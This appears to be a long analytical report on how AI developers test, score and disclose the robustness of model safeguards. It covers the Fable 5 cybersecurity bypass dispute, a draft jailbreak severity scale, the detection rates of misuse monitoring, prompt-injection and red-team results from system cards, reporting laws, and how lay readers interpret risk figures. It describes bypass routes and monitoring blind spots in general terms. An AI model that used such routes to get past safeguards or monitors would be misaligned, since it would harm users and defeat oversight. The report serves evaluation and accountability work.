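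Anthropic objected the same day. It said the government's letter gave no specific details and officials had offered only verbal evidence. It described the flaws as minor and already known, and said other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that recalling models over such findings would essentially halt new releases if the government applied that standard across the industry.

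The company then trained a new classifier against the reported technique. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

The government gave a shorter public account. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in its newsletter *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* as saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Lutnick reportedly wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, collaborate on future releases and notify the government of malicious activity. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

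Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI, the government's testing centre, reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's account of CAISI's view, so it is weaker evidence than a published assessment from CAISI would be.

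### What the Amazon bypass added

Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws. If these results are right, the answers Amazon obtained gave attackers almost nothing they didn't already have.

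The results are weaker evidence about the technique itself, because on other software it might have led Fable 5 to flaws that weaker models would miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos-level models, but the comparison it describes covers only the flaws in the report. A more direct check would apply the technique to software with flaws that only the strongest model can find.

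The Center for AI Safety and Anthropic also disagree about whether the safeguards failed. The Center says they were supposed to block this type of use. Anthropic calls it a borderline case within a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that its filters block as a precaution. On that view, Amazon got past a filter, but this was not a full bypass because the answers did not meet a criterion of harm.

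Anthropic later published four categories of cybersecurity requests, from prohibited to benign. It puts exploit development in the "high-risk dual use" category, which Fable's filters should block. The one demonstration in Amazon's report arguably belongs there, even if weaker models could write it too. For finding flaws, however, the boundary depends on other companies' products, because Anthropic aims to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. The same answer could therefore count as harmful in June and acceptable in December if those models improve.

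### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a bypass was, which Anthropic says adds uncertainty whenever someone finds a new one. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The draft has four axes:

| Axis | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The bypass takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
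| Breadth | The same technique works on more kinds of target or task |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes less effort and less skill with AI |
| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain the technique more easily |

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level: CJS-0 (none or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the provisional level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the level is CJS-0.

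A bypass that is posted on a public forum and works on the first try would score highly for discoverability and ease. But if it only gets the assistant to point out an old flaw that every security scanner already detects, the capability gain is zero, so the bypass is rated CJS-0.

Suppose another public technique also works on the first try, but lets users find serious, previously unknown flaws in many kinds of software, including flaws that experts could not find with existing tools. It would get top scores on all four axes and be rated CJS-4. If only one trusted researcher knew the technique and had needed months to develop it, it would score zero for discoverability and its total would be lower. Publishing it would then raise the total without any change to the model.

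Scores can also fall over time, as Anthropic's example shows. A bypass that found Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, would score much lower today, when every scanner detects the flaw, than it would have in December 2021 if no other tool could find it then. Developers should therefore date their scores and list the tools they used for comparison.

On this scale, Amazon's finding would be CJS-0 if Anthropic's account of the evidence is right. This calls for some caution about who does the scoring, because Anthropic published the draft just after a dispute in which its main defence was that the bypass added nothing, and under the draft that judgement alone can end the assessment. The rule is sensible, since a bypass that gives attackers nothing new should not close a product, but someone other than the developer should check the score for capability gain.

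A moving baseline can also understate the risk that several companies create together. If they release equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, bypassing any one model might seem to add little beyond the others, even though together the models have made attacks much easier. One remedy would be to publish a second score against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available at the start of the year.

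In assessing capability gain, the draft also gives the most weight to help that is useful to experts. GAO's plans mainly saved time for people posing as novices. The CJS scale doesn't cover physical attacks, but a similar scale that did could easily give those plans a low score. Whether that score would be right depends on how many attackers lack only time and basic knowledge.

Anthropic calls the framework an early draft, asks for criticism and expects to revise it. Until other developers agree on a version, a CJS level is best read as one company's judgement, with the four separate scores published alongside it so that others can dispute them.

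### What monitoring records add and miss

A developer has evidence about its deployed system that outside testers lack. Traffic shows how often the filters block ordinary users and which harmful requests people make. The developer can use these numbers to weight a coverage table. Account investigations also show what attackers are trying to do. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that users in Yemen had tried and failed to use its model to build missiles, according to ABC News.

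Google (2026) testified to the US House of Representatives that it had discovered a criminal who had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, meaning code that attacks a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Evidence like this can reveal severe misuse, but it doesn't show how common it is.

Enforcement counts have the same limitation. OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). If the number doubled the following quarter, the cause might be more misuse, better detection or a lower threshold for referral.

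The most important gap in this evidence is undetected bypasses. The conversations may be in the logs, but nobody has marked them as bypasses. A company that reports no serious bypasses may have excellent safeguards or poor monitoring. Legal duties to report incidents don't solve this, because a company can report only what it notices. When an open-weight model runs on a user's own computer, the developer normally has no logs.

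Planted tests can help estimate how many bypasses monitoring misses. Suppose trusted testers carry out 40 bypasses from ordinary-looking accounts, and the monitoring team, which doesn't know about them, detects 12, a detection rate of 30%. If the team also finds 60 real bypasses in the same period, the estimated total is 60 / 0.30, or 200. The Wilson interval for the detection rate runs from about 18% to 45%, so the total could be from about 130 to 330. The estimate assumes that real bypasses are as easy to detect as planted ones. Careful attackers are probably harder to detect, in which case the estimate is too low.

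GAO's covert accounts were a small test of this kind. Brinsa reports that one company suspended GAO's account after the testing ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the day after testing, when the investigators already had their plans, though GAO could not tell whether safeguards or errors were responsible. Four accounts are too few to estimate a detection rate, but they confirm that monitoring can act too late when a user needs only a few hours of help.

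Developers should record when a bypass first worked, when they detected it, when they restricted access and when they fixed it. In the Fable 5 case, 18 days passed between the government's directive and the end of the controls. That is within the month that Clymer and colleagues allow for a response, and the suspension kept the public from exploiting the weakness in the meantime. But Anthropic's timeline doesn't give the date Amazon's researchers first got the technique to work, so it doesn't show how long the model was exposed.

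A developer can search for past bypasses only in the data it has kept. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, which lets it study bypasses after they happen. If a company deletes conversations after 30 days and learns of a technique on 1 September, it can look for earlier uses only as far back as early August. Longer retention would help investigators but reduce customers' privacy.

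### Retesting after a change

Anthropic reports that its new classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. This is good evidence that the classifier works against that technique, but it isn't a bypass rate for Fable 5, because a slightly different version of the technique might still get through. Anthropic also says that the classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but it doesn't give a number, so outsiders can't judge the trade-off.

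A retest needs to cover whatever the change could have affected:

| Change | Possible problem | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| A patch against one technique | It misses variants or blocks harmless requests | The original technique, new variants and matched harmless requests |
| A looser filter | It lets through harmful requests that it used to block | Harmful requests near the new boundary, and the layers behind the filter |
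| A stronger model behind the same filters | An old bypass gives more dangerous help | Known bypasses, with a new severity score |
| A new fallback model | Blocked users get more capable answers | Harmful requests that trigger the fallback |
| New monitoring thresholds | Harmful accounts stay active for longer | Planted accounts, with the time to detection |

People who did not build the patch should write the variants, because its developers are likely to test the cases they already had in mind. The test should keep the original goals and a private set, as in any comparison over time.

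In an earlier case, government testers found a weakness so severe that Anthropic restructured its entire safeguard architecture rather than patching the weakness, according to CyberScoop. After a change like that, old results for individual layers may no longer apply, so the developer should retest the full stack.

Changes that make a product more useful need the same care. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter in August, it verified that the new filter would still "generally trigger" for harmful content and for research that could serve harmful or legitimate purposes. Bypass rates from before and after the update would have been more informative than that phrase. According to the update announcement, Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests, whereas Opus 4.8 took over blocked cybersecurity requests in June. If a developer replaces a fallback model with a stronger one, malicious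 users may get better help even when the filter blocks their requests.

All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the spring, and Google noted that GAO had tested earlier models. They may well be right, but Brinsa argues that such promises don't replace new tests. GAO shared its findings with the companies on request, so repeating the same conversations might mostly show whether they had fixed those particular failures. A more convincing retest would run both the original scenarios and new ones several times on every platform, again without warning the companies.

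## What published safety reports disclose

When a company says its safeguards have improved, outsiders usually look for evidence in the new model's system card. These cards have become long and fairly detailed, but one card can contain results for several combinations of safeguards. A percentage that readers take as the product's overall score may come from a test that omitted some of the product's safeguards.

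### Four tests of one model

The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a good case study because Anthropic describes many of the test conditions. The results apply only to that release, and Anthropic has since released a successor (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

The table covers four of the card's tests. The last one tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a coding agent reads. The victim is usually the user. "Not given" means the information does not appear with the result.

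| | Single harmful requests | Malicious coding requests | Attempts by outside specialists | Prompt injection in coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers switched on | Model, with and without a system prompt | Model with a system prompt | Model and filters | Model, filters and fallback model, with and without injection probes |
| Goals | 16 policy areas in 7 languages; number of prompts not given | 61 prompts | Number of tasks not given | 40 scenarios |
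| Attempts | Not given | 10 per prompt | Over 6,500 requests in about 74 hours | 200 per scenario |
| Confidence interval | Given | Not given | No rate reported | Not given |
| False refusal rate | 0% and 0.34% | 1.6% | Not given | Not given |
| Who ran the test | Anthropic | Anthropic | Trajectory Labs | Gray Swan |

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. In tests of single requests, 94.67% of the model's answers were harmless without a system prompt, compared with 99.53% with the one from claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site. The share of harmful answers was therefore about eleven times as high without the system prompt (5.33% against 0.47%).

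When Anthropic sent its own list of harmful requests in these seven languages to the model without a system prompt, the model gave some help about one time in 19. The production filters were off, so this figure is not a bypass rate for any product. Anthropic also graded strictly, so some of the help it counted was minor. Many of the flagged answers about illegal drugs discouraged drug use but included practical detail.

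The difference between the two configurations matters most to companies that build products on the model, since they write their own system prompts. In longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model behaved appropriately from start to finish 60% of the time without a system prompt and 94% of the time with the claude.ai system prompt. A company building a support chatbot cannot assume it will get the higher figure.

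### What the intervals leave out

Anthropic reports margins of error of 0.73 percentage points for the 94.67% result and 0.08 for the 99.53% result. If these are ordinary 95% confidence intervals for independent answers, they imply about 3,600 answers in the first configuration and 28,000 in the second. Clustering or a different method of calculation could also explain the difference in margins. Anthropic does not give the number of answers or the method with the results, so readers cannot tell which explanation is correct.

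None of the four results includes the grader's error rate either. A false positive rate of 0.5% would be enough to account for all the failures Anthropic reports for claude.ai.

The card gives no confidence intervals for the test of malicious coding requests, but readers can estimate them from the number of prompts and runs it reports. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of 610 requests (61 prompts, each run ten times). If all the runs were independent, the Wilson interval would be about 88% to 92%. If the ten runs of each prompt always had the same result, there would be only 61 independent observations, and the interval would widen to about 80% to 96%.

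Claude Opus 5 refused 83.6% of the same requests, which is outside the narrower interval but inside the wider one. A prompt-by-prompt comparison would show more clearly whether Mythos 5.1 is better. Anthropic warns that it highlights the best scores without taking the margin of error into account.

### When another model gives the answer

Gray Swan's automated attacker succeeded in 9.26% of its prompt injection attempts against Fable 5.1 in coding, and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. But Fable 5.1 itself answered only about 5% of the requests that received a valid response. The cybersecurity filter sent the rest to the fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8.

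No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly. The true rate for such requests is probably below about 0.8%, by the rule of three. But the filter selected these requests, so Fable 5.1 might have done worse on the rest. The 9.26% is a reasonable result for the service customers receive in these scenarios, but a poor measure of the model named in the table.

Adding probes that look for injected instructions reduced the share of successful attempts to 2.05%. The number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once fell much less, from 31 to 18. This second measure matters more to a buyer who expects persistent attackers.

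The same card reports a 0.3% success rate for prompt injection against Fable 5.1 in coding, measured on a Gray Swan benchmark that reuses attacks from public contests and allows up to 15 attempts. In the test with 40 scenarios, the attacker succeeded in 78% of them, but Gray Swan had trained it on those scenarios, using earlier Claude models, and gave it 200 attempts at each. Anthropic calls this setup deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually cannot practise on their target and may be caught if they keep trying. Either figure can be quoted honestly, but they give different impressions of the model's security.

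### Eleven breaks or none

Trajectory Labs, one of the companies that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that Fable 5.1 had given only help that its policy allows. In four sessions, the testers ended up with a working exploit, but a second, weaker model had supplied the critical steps.

The count therefore depends on the criterion for harm. It is zero if Fable 5.1 must produce the exploit alone, and four if an attacker with access to Fable 5.1 only has to reach the goal. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well without Fable 5.1. A control in which the same specialists attempted the same tasks with only a weaker model would test this.

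Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the testers' count along with its own interpretation. Many readers would otherwise have seen only that Trajectory Labs found no universal bypass in about 74 hours. If testers find bypasses at a constant rate, that result suggests that finding a universal one takes at least 25 hours of similar work on average, which is a fairly weak assurance.

The card's summary instead says that Anthropic found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". Critical is the top level of the company's draft severity scale, so the statement does not rule out that someone found a bypass of high severity. When Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic reported that testers had found no universal bypass. The two statements use different criteria, so comparing them does not show whether the safeguards improved.

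In the September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that the model refused malicious requests in agent tests less often than the other models it compared. It also reports that the model's cybersecurity safeguards are about as robust as those of Fable 5.1. These findings can both be true because the agent tests left out the additional production safeguards.

### Two refusal rates that look alike

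OpenAI and Anthropic have both published refusal rates of about 90% for requests related to hacking.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| Refusal rate | 91.5% | 90.3% |
| Requests | Hacking-related tests built to defeat refusal | 61 malicious requests to a coding agent |
| Rate for an earlier model | 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.7% for Claude Mythos 5 |

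The rates do not show which model is safer, or whether the two are about equally safe, because the companies ran different tests. OpenAI used requests meant to get past the model's training, whereas Anthropic tested whether a coding agent recognises malicious work. Astra might score higher than Mythos 5.1 on both sets or lower on both. The earlier models' scores are more useful for comparison. Astra improved a great deal on OpenAI's set, while Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's. Neither comparison includes the full safeguard stack.

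A shared benchmark removes some of these problems. On Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. One organisation ran the tests, using attacks from the same pool. But Anthropic's models had their blocking filters switched on, and Opus 4.8 answered in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public endpoints, which may have had extra safeguards. The result is decent evidence about the services as tested, but much weaker evidence about how well each company trained its model.

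Gray Swan did not test Qwen 3.8, from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the benchmark's tasks in which an agent operates a computer through its screen. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 were on these tasks, so an overall score for Qwen would leave out the part of the benchmark where Fable 5.1 did worst.

### Results that change after publication

Gray Swan found that tests labelled "without thinking" in earlier Anthropic cards had let the models reason before answering. A default setting had changed, and the test program had not explicitly switched reasoning off. Anthropic disclosed the mistake and corrected the settings for the Fable 5.1 card.

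Routine updates to tests change the scores of older models from card to card. A reader comparing Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 should therefore take both figures from the newer card. If the figures come from different cards, the difference between them could partly reflect a change in the test.

OpenAI revised its card for GPT-6 Astra six days after publishing it. According to the change log, OpenAI clarified which alignment tests it had built after training the model and added that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. These changes concern the model's own conduct, not its safeguards against misuse, but it matters when either kind of test was built, because a model cannot have trained on a test that did not yet exist. Since cards can change after publication, quotations from them should include the version's date.

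### Reviews of system cards

Outside reviewers can check a system card without access to the model. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research organisation Simula, compares the transparency and verifiability of that card with those of four earlier Anthropic cards and cards from OpenAI and Google. Such a review can establish whether a card gives the number of attempts in a test, but someone has to repeat the test to find out whether the result is right.

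Broader surveys provide less information about safeguards. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scored 13 companies on how openly they describe their models and business. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. New questions and newly included companies may explain part of the fall. The index covers subjects such as training data as well as safety, so a company could score well and still publish bypass rates that readers cannot interpret.

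Individual critics sometimes notice things that a checklist would miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the model fell short of its higher threshold for biological risk, but objects that readers cannot tell what result would have crossed it. In one exercise, graders estimated that the participants' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Without a threshold set in advance, a developer can describe almost any such increase as still too small. The same problem arises with safeguards if a developer publishes a bypass rate but not the rate that would have delayed the release.

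### What standards and laws require

Several standards would fill some of these gaps. The template that accompanies the AI Security Institute's five-step process gives developers concrete questions to answer about their safeguards. The institute also sees value in sending the developer's final justification to third parties for criticism.

STREAM, a standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025, is more specific about reporting. A report that follows it should state which model version the evaluators tested, how they graded the answers, how many runs they made, which safeguards were active and how uncertain the results are. It should also state what results would have changed the developer's conclusion, which Mowshowitz wanted to know. But STREAM covers tests of dangerous capabilities, starting with chemistry and biology, so developers would have to adapt it to safeguards,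 for example by adding attempt budgets and false refusal rates.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more legal weight because, although signing is voluntary, it helps companies meet binding duties under the EU AI Act. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models, with evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Five samples are far too few to estimate a grader's error rate, although they may reveal a badly chosen prompt or an absurd grading rule. The public may see only a summary of the report.

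US state laws affect the reporting of safeguard results less directly. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, but not a bypass rate or an attempt budget. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days, but a bypass that causes no harm would not normally count as one.

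New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the reporting period to 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in The Paypers. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits could be more useful than the reporting duties for checking safeguard results if auditors can see the tests themselves.

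| Standard or law | Most useful requirement for safeguard results | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute's principles and template | Evidence that third parties have gathered or assessed | No |
| STREAM | Active safeguards, grading, runs, uncertainty and the result that would change the conclusion | No |
| NIST's guidance on AI evaluations | Sound estimates of uncertainty | No |
| EU code of practice | Results and sample answers for the regulator | Voluntary to sign, but the law behind it is binding |
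| California | Public summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role | Yes |
| New York | Published safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours | Yes, from January 2027 |
| Illinois | Annual independent audits | Yes, with audits from 2028 |

The voluntary documents contain the most detailed requests for information about test conditions. A developer could therefore meet its legal duties in California and still publish a refusal rate without saying how many prompts it had tested.

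### How much detail to publish

Developers have good reason to withhold some information. A transcript of a successful bypass could let people repeat it, and an exact description of what triggers a filter could help them avoid it. The AI Security Institute accepts that some details are commercially sensitive and that not everyone involved needs to see all of them.

Secrecy also hides mistakes, such as the faulty prompts in the political activities test. If a developer withholds the answers and grading rules as well, outsiders cannot tell whether a low bypass rate reflects strong safeguards or a weak test.

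Security is a good reason to withhold transcripts, but it does not explain why a card gives a percentage without the number of prompts behind it. An attacker would get almost no help from the number of goals, the attempts per goal, the confidence interval, the grader's error rate or the false refusal rate. These are also among the details most often missing from the four tests of Fable 5.1.

Deciding whether to disclose untested areas is harder. A list of untested languages would help a hospital decide whether to buy the system, but it would also show attackers where to start. A developer could publish the share of its coverage table that it has tested and give the full table to auditors and large customers. Withholding the list probably protects very little if anyone could find the weaknesses in an hour.

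After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic published a list of this general kind, with four categories of cybersecurity requests. Attackers may learn something from the list, but they could find out much of it by sending requests. Security teams can use it to see which of their tasks the filters are likely to interrupt.

Redacted reports are one compromise between full disclosure and secrecy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is the redacted public version of a longer assessment. It breaks the argument about the risk from misaligned models into separate claims and includes sections on limitations and on the scope of the redactions. Readers can therefore follow and dispute the reasoning, but they cannot tell whether a missing passage would have weakened the conclusion. California's law partly addresses this by requiring developers to describe and justify their redactions, as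 far as security allows, and to keep the full text for five years.

An outside auditor could read the full version and state publicly whether the redacted material would change the conclusion. For safeguard tests, the auditor would also need to choose some of the goals, grade a random sample of the answers and publish a count that the developer cannot edit. The developer usually pays the auditor and controls access, so a contract that guarantees publication matters as much as technical skill. The auditor's own count should be public because the developer may apply a different criterion to the same transcripts, as the case of the 11 candidate breaks shows.

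Security concerns can limit what auditors can test as well as what they can publish. Anthropic now requires external evaluators to keep its blocking filters on because its models have become more capable. This reduces the risk that a test will release dangerous help, and it gives evaluators a realistic view of the full system. But they have a harder time checking how much protection would remain if the filters failed, so they have to rely mainly on Anthropic's own results for that.

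## How non-expert readers understand the results

A safety report can disclose every test condition and still mislead a first-time reader. A hospital manager choosing an assistant may look only at a figure such as 4.5% and could easily conclude that the assistant gives harmful help to one user in 22. No published experiment appears to have tested how well people without technical training understand a bypass rate or a false refusal rate. Designers of public safety summaries therefore have to rely on related evidence, mostly research on medical risks and official statistics, along with a few tests of labels on AI products. This evidence is a reasonable guide to how people read small risks, but it is of little use for judging whether readers understand what a persistent attacker can do, because nobody is trying to make a drug's side effects more likely.

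### Frequencies, denominators and relative changes

A natural frequency is a count out of a stated group, such as "9 of 200 goals" instead of "4.5%". *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions*, a review of medical studies by Akl, Oxman and colleagues, found that people probably understand natural frequencies better than percentages when they read about diagnostic or screening tests. *Risk literacy assessment of general practitioners and medical students* puts the effect at 0.69 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.93), which is large for a change of wording.

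Frequencies help most when a reader has to combine several numbers. Suppose 1% of a system's answers are bypasses, and a grader flags 90% of the bypasses and 1% of the other answers. Few people could work out from these percentages what share of the flagged answers are bypasses, but counts make it easier. Of 1,000 answers, 10 are bypasses, and the grader flags 9 of them. It also flags about 10 of the other 990, so only about half of the flagged answers are bypasses.

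A bypass rate by itself requires no such calculation, so the benefit is probably smaller. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a systematic review, describes two randomised web experiments on side effects, with 148 and 137 participants, which suggested that some readers can understand natural frequencies more accurately than percentages. In safety results, a count also makes clear which group is being measured. "4.5%" could refer to users, conversations or attempts, but "9 of 200 goals" makes the hospital manager's mistake less likely.

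The size of the denominator also affects how well people understand a risk. *Exploring health literacy and preferences for risk communication among medical oncology patients* found that between 61% and 65% of cancer patients understood risks with small denominators, such as 1 in 5, but only 36% understood risks with large ones. Very small risks cause similar trouble. In an experiment in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, people who saw a 2% risk had about three times the odds of reporting the percentage correctly as people who saw a 0.01% risk.

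A single figure is probably easier to understand as "1 in 22" than as "9 of 200", but a safety summary needs at least two figures, and these are harder to compare when their denominators differ. A reader who sees "1 in 22" for bypasses and "1 in 14" for false refusals has to work out that the smaller number means the higher rate. Readers may also compare only the top numbers, a mistake called denominator neglect. "12 of 1,000 attempts" would then look worse than "9 of 200 goals", although the second rate is nearly four times as high. Using one denominator throughout avoids the problem. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a paper on explaining fracture risks, says that icon arrays, which are pictures of the whole group with the affected members coloured in, also reduce denominator neglect.

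Changes between versions are even easier to misread. After the developer in that example updated the output filter, the number of goals reached fell from 9 to 3 of 200. The developer could call this "67% fewer" or "6 fewer in every 200". Akl and colleagues concluded that people may perceive relative reductions as larger and find them more persuasive, and that relative figures could lead to misinterpretation. None of the comparisons they reviewed measured what people then did, so the effect on real decisions is less certain. Still, a relative figure alone leaves out the starting point. For example, Anthropic stated that an update cut diverted biology questions by about 85%, but a biologist cannot tell from that figure alone how often the new filter will interrupt them.

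### Words in place of numbers

Readers judge risks less accurately when words replace numbers. The review of medicine leaflets describes a study of 120 patients taking statins, which lower cholesterol. Patients who read that a side effect was "common" estimated its frequency at 34.2% on average, compared with 8.1% for those who read the equivalent number. For "rare", the estimates were 18.0% and 2.1%. A developer who writes that bypasses are "rare" therefore cannot know whether the word will alarm or reassure a given reader.

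The words "good" and "very good" are no clearer. The cancer patients varied substantially in what they understood by them, and both are grades in a leading AI safety benchmark.

Adding a number to a vague word does not always make it clearer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people about chatbots that display their confidence in an answer, for example as "85%". Some took the figure as the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Several people switched between meanings during the interview. "95.5% safe" can cause the same confusion, because readers can't tell from "safe" what the testers counted.

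### Drug facts boxes

The closest well-tested precedent for a one-page safety summary is the drug facts box, a table that shows a medicine's benefits and harms in numbers. Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and H. Gilbert Welch of Dartmouth Medical School developed it because drug advertisements in the United States gave no data on how well the drugs worked. Their box for the sleeping pill Lunesta shows that people who took the drug fell asleep in 30 minutes, compared with 45 minutes for people who took a placebo. Readers can use the table to decide whether falling asleep 15 minutes sooner is worth the side effects.

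The researchers tested the boxes in two randomised trials, described in HealthDay's *Ads Featuring 'Drug Facts Box' Help Educate Consumers*. In the first, 231 adults saw advertisements for two kinds of heartburn drug. One group received drug facts boxes with the advertisements, and the other received the usual "brief summary" of risks. The second trial made the same comparison with 219 adults and advertisements for preventive drugs, including a statin. According to Dartmouth Medicine, the data were real but the drug names were invented, so participants could not rely on a brand they knew.

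People who had the boxes understood the drugs' benefits much better. In WNYC's *How Well Does A Drug Work?*, one of the researchers says 68% of them chose the objectively better drug, and calls this a dramatic improvement.

The trials are good evidence that ordinary readers can use a table of numbers, but weaker evidence that the table format itself helped them. *Risk communication in tables versus text* notes that most studies of fact boxes compared them with material that had different content. One experiment used a long and difficult official leaflet that lacked some of the information in the box. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* reports that only two small trials met the criteria of a guideline on health information, and that the guideline made no clear recommendation. A safety summary might therefore help mainly because it includes facts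 that advertisements leave out, in which case choosing what to include deserves more care than the layout.

In a study of Australian medicine leaflets, readers overlooked information on a medicine's benefits when it was brief and placed in the section on side effects (*Exploring consumer opinions on the presentation of side-effects information*). Readers could also miss a false refusal rate placed in a paragraph about attacks, so it should have its own line.

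*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest equivalent study with AI. The study compared cards with full reports, using 235 participants. Each document covered the risks and benefits of a hypothetical AI system, such as a supermarket checkout that recognises faces. The 105 participants from the general public wrote to the system's operator, either to ask for the system's removal or to thank the operator for it. Each participant did the task twice, once with a card and once with a report on a different system.

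| Members of the public | Full report | Card |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality of the email, out of 5 | 1.91 | 2.92 |
| Average time for the task | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 49 | 63 |
| Share who preferred this format | 30% | 70% |

Two of the researchers graded the emails without knowing which format the writer had used. They gave higher grades to emails that made a clear recommendation and drew on the material, which a writer could do without understanding the risks correctly. But both groups received largely the same content, unlike in many trials of drug facts boxes, so the improvement probably came from the shorter format.

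### Labels on AI products

Experiments show that a label can change how much people trust an AI product even when it carries no information about the product. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026), 100 people saw fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, some of which carried a traffic-light label for low, intermediate or high trustworthiness. Participants knew the label's seven criteria, but not how these combined into a colour or what a product needed for green. Pfeuffer assigned the colours at random, yet better colours still raised trust, acceptance and willingness to use the product by a large margin.

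Participants rated products without a label about the same as those with an intermediate one. A developer who expects a red label would do better to publish none, unless labels are compulsory. If people treat missing safety results the same way, they will assume a model is moderately safe in a language it wasn't tested in. That is a good reason to write "nobody tested this" instead of leaving the language out.

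Other tests found smaller effects. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change their judgements of specific driving scenarios, but it made them more inclined to see the AI as benevolent. A safety label with this effect would be unhelpful, because it would change readers' feelings about the system without improving their judgement of what it does. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) also cites a study that found no effect of AI certification labels.

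Warren and colleagues tested confidence indicators on 5,151 American adults, each of whom read one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Participants rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for those marked low-confidence. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the indicators no longer affected their trust. A safety label may similarly influence which assistant people choose but have little effect after they have seen the assistant fail.

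### AILuminate's five grades

AILuminate, the benchmark from MLCommons, gives each system one of five grades. *AILuminate* (2025), the paper that introduces version 1.0, says the overall grade should help nontechnical users answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a system. The grade depends on the share of answers that violate the benchmark's rules, usually divided by the same share for a reference system.

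| Grade | Share of violating answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | At most half the reference system's share |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference system's share |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference system's share |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference system's share |

The reference combines the two best-scoring systems with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The benchmark uses whichever of the two has more violations, so at least two such systems always earn Good or better. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes Good as a competitive level of safety given the present state of the art, but a school might understandably misread it as "good enough for children".

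A relative grade does not show the actual failure rate. Suppose the reference system gives violating answers to 10% of requests about one hazard and 1% of requests about another. A system that fails on 4% of the first kind and 2% of the second is graded Very Good on the first hazard and Fair on the second. A parent comparing those grades would conclude that the system is safer on the first hazard, although it fails there twice as often.

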